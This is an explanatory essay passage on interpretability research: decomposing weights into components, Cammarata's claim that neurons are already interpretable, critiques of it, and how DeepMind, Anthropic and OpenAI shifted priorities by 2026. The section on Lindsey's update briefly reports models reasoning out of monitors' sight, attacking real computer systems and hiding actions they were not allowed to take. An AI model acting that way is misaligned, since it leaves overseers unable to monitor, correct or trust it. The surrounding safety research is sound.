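Some researchers still want to reverse-engineer whole networks, but without starting from activations. One proposal is to decompose the model's parameters, the fixed weights it computes with, into a sum of simpler components. The goal is to find components such that each input needs only a few of them.

For example, a layer that doubles its first input and triples its second has the weight matrix

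$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component alone gives the same output as the whole layer on the input (1, 0), and the second alone does so on (0, 1). If both kinds of input occur, this split describes two separate mechanisms.

The approach may make completeness easier to check. An SAE's error can be measured only on activations that someone has collected, so it can't reveal a feature that never occurs in the sample. The weights can be examined even if no one has run the model on text containing that feature. A researcher who had explained only the first component would still see an unexplained 3 in the matrix, even if the data never included the input (0, 1).

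It would not fully solve the problem of rare features, because the split still depends on the inputs. If the two inputs always occurred together, as (1, 1), the simplest description would be a single component equal to W, and the researcher would see one mechanism instead of two. The researcher would also have to work out what the unexplained 3 does without an example of it in use. In a large model, rarely used mechanisms would share weights with common ones, so the remainder would be much harder to interpret than a single number.

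### Returning to neurons

The other route is to study the model's own neurons again. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues for it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay he calls a working hypothesis. He thinks researchers misread the evidence that made them turn to SAEs. In 2019, he and Olah found a car feature in an image classifier that seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, which became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published example that fits the pattern.

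He also retrained the image classifier with ordinary improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99% to 100% of those in the improved version's last layer were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

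His claim about language models has less support so far. In preliminary checks on Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative values, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He says many neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one and expanded from it. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". He warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job.

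*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable, and easy to describe concisely. It compares neurons with random directions, which is important because SAEs trained on random networks also produced latents that were easy to describe.

In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the essay important but overstated in places. An automated study that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and Mowshowitz warns that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. He quotes a remark that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's study of SAEs on GPT-4, were much less excited than people outside the field.

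If Cammarata is right, part of the enumeration problem becomes much easier, because neurons are real units of the model that can be counted and listed in full. The descriptions would still be incomplete. In a model with 2 million neurons, and so 4 million poles, 2% to 4% would be 80,000 to 160,000 poles that nobody understands. A description could also miss a neuron's rare uses. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

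Olah's coffee shop example also remains a difficulty. A model with a few million neurons can't have one for each of a billion facts, so it must represent most of them with combinations of neurons. A complete list of neurons wouldn't show which combinations the model uses, just as a complete list of words doesn't show which sentences someone will write. A safety argument would need to cover the combinations, and nobody has shown how to list them.

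### What the laboratories pursued by late 2026

Google DeepMind's team went further in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Smith and six colleagues, describes the team's shift over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and choosing those where the team has an advantage over other researchers.

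Anthropic, whose researchers did the most to develop the idea of a full decomposition, made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the company's interpretability team had mainly aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable components. By December 2026, the team had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its current work includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic research on how models think and generalise.

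Lindsey's reasons mostly concern the need for interpretability now. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was representing when it acted. These reasons would apply even if a complete list of features were achievable in the long run.

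SAEs remain in use at Anthropic for narrower purposes. In June 2026, members of its fellowship programme described a new version, the turn-averaged SAE, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) and called SAEs a valuable tool. The October edition of *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a new version of a different method, the Jacobian lens. The lens measures how small changes to an activation affect the model's later computation, averages these effects over many tokens, and uses the result to read out the concepts the model represents at a middle layer. The new version sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. A method like this can help someone investigate a particular answer even if it doesn't list everything the model could represent.

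OpenAI's direction is harder to judge from the outside. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, from November 2026, reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This suggests that ambitious reverse-engineering still attracts interest at OpenAI, though with a focus on neurons rather than the dictionaries it had scaled up to GPT-4 two years earlier.
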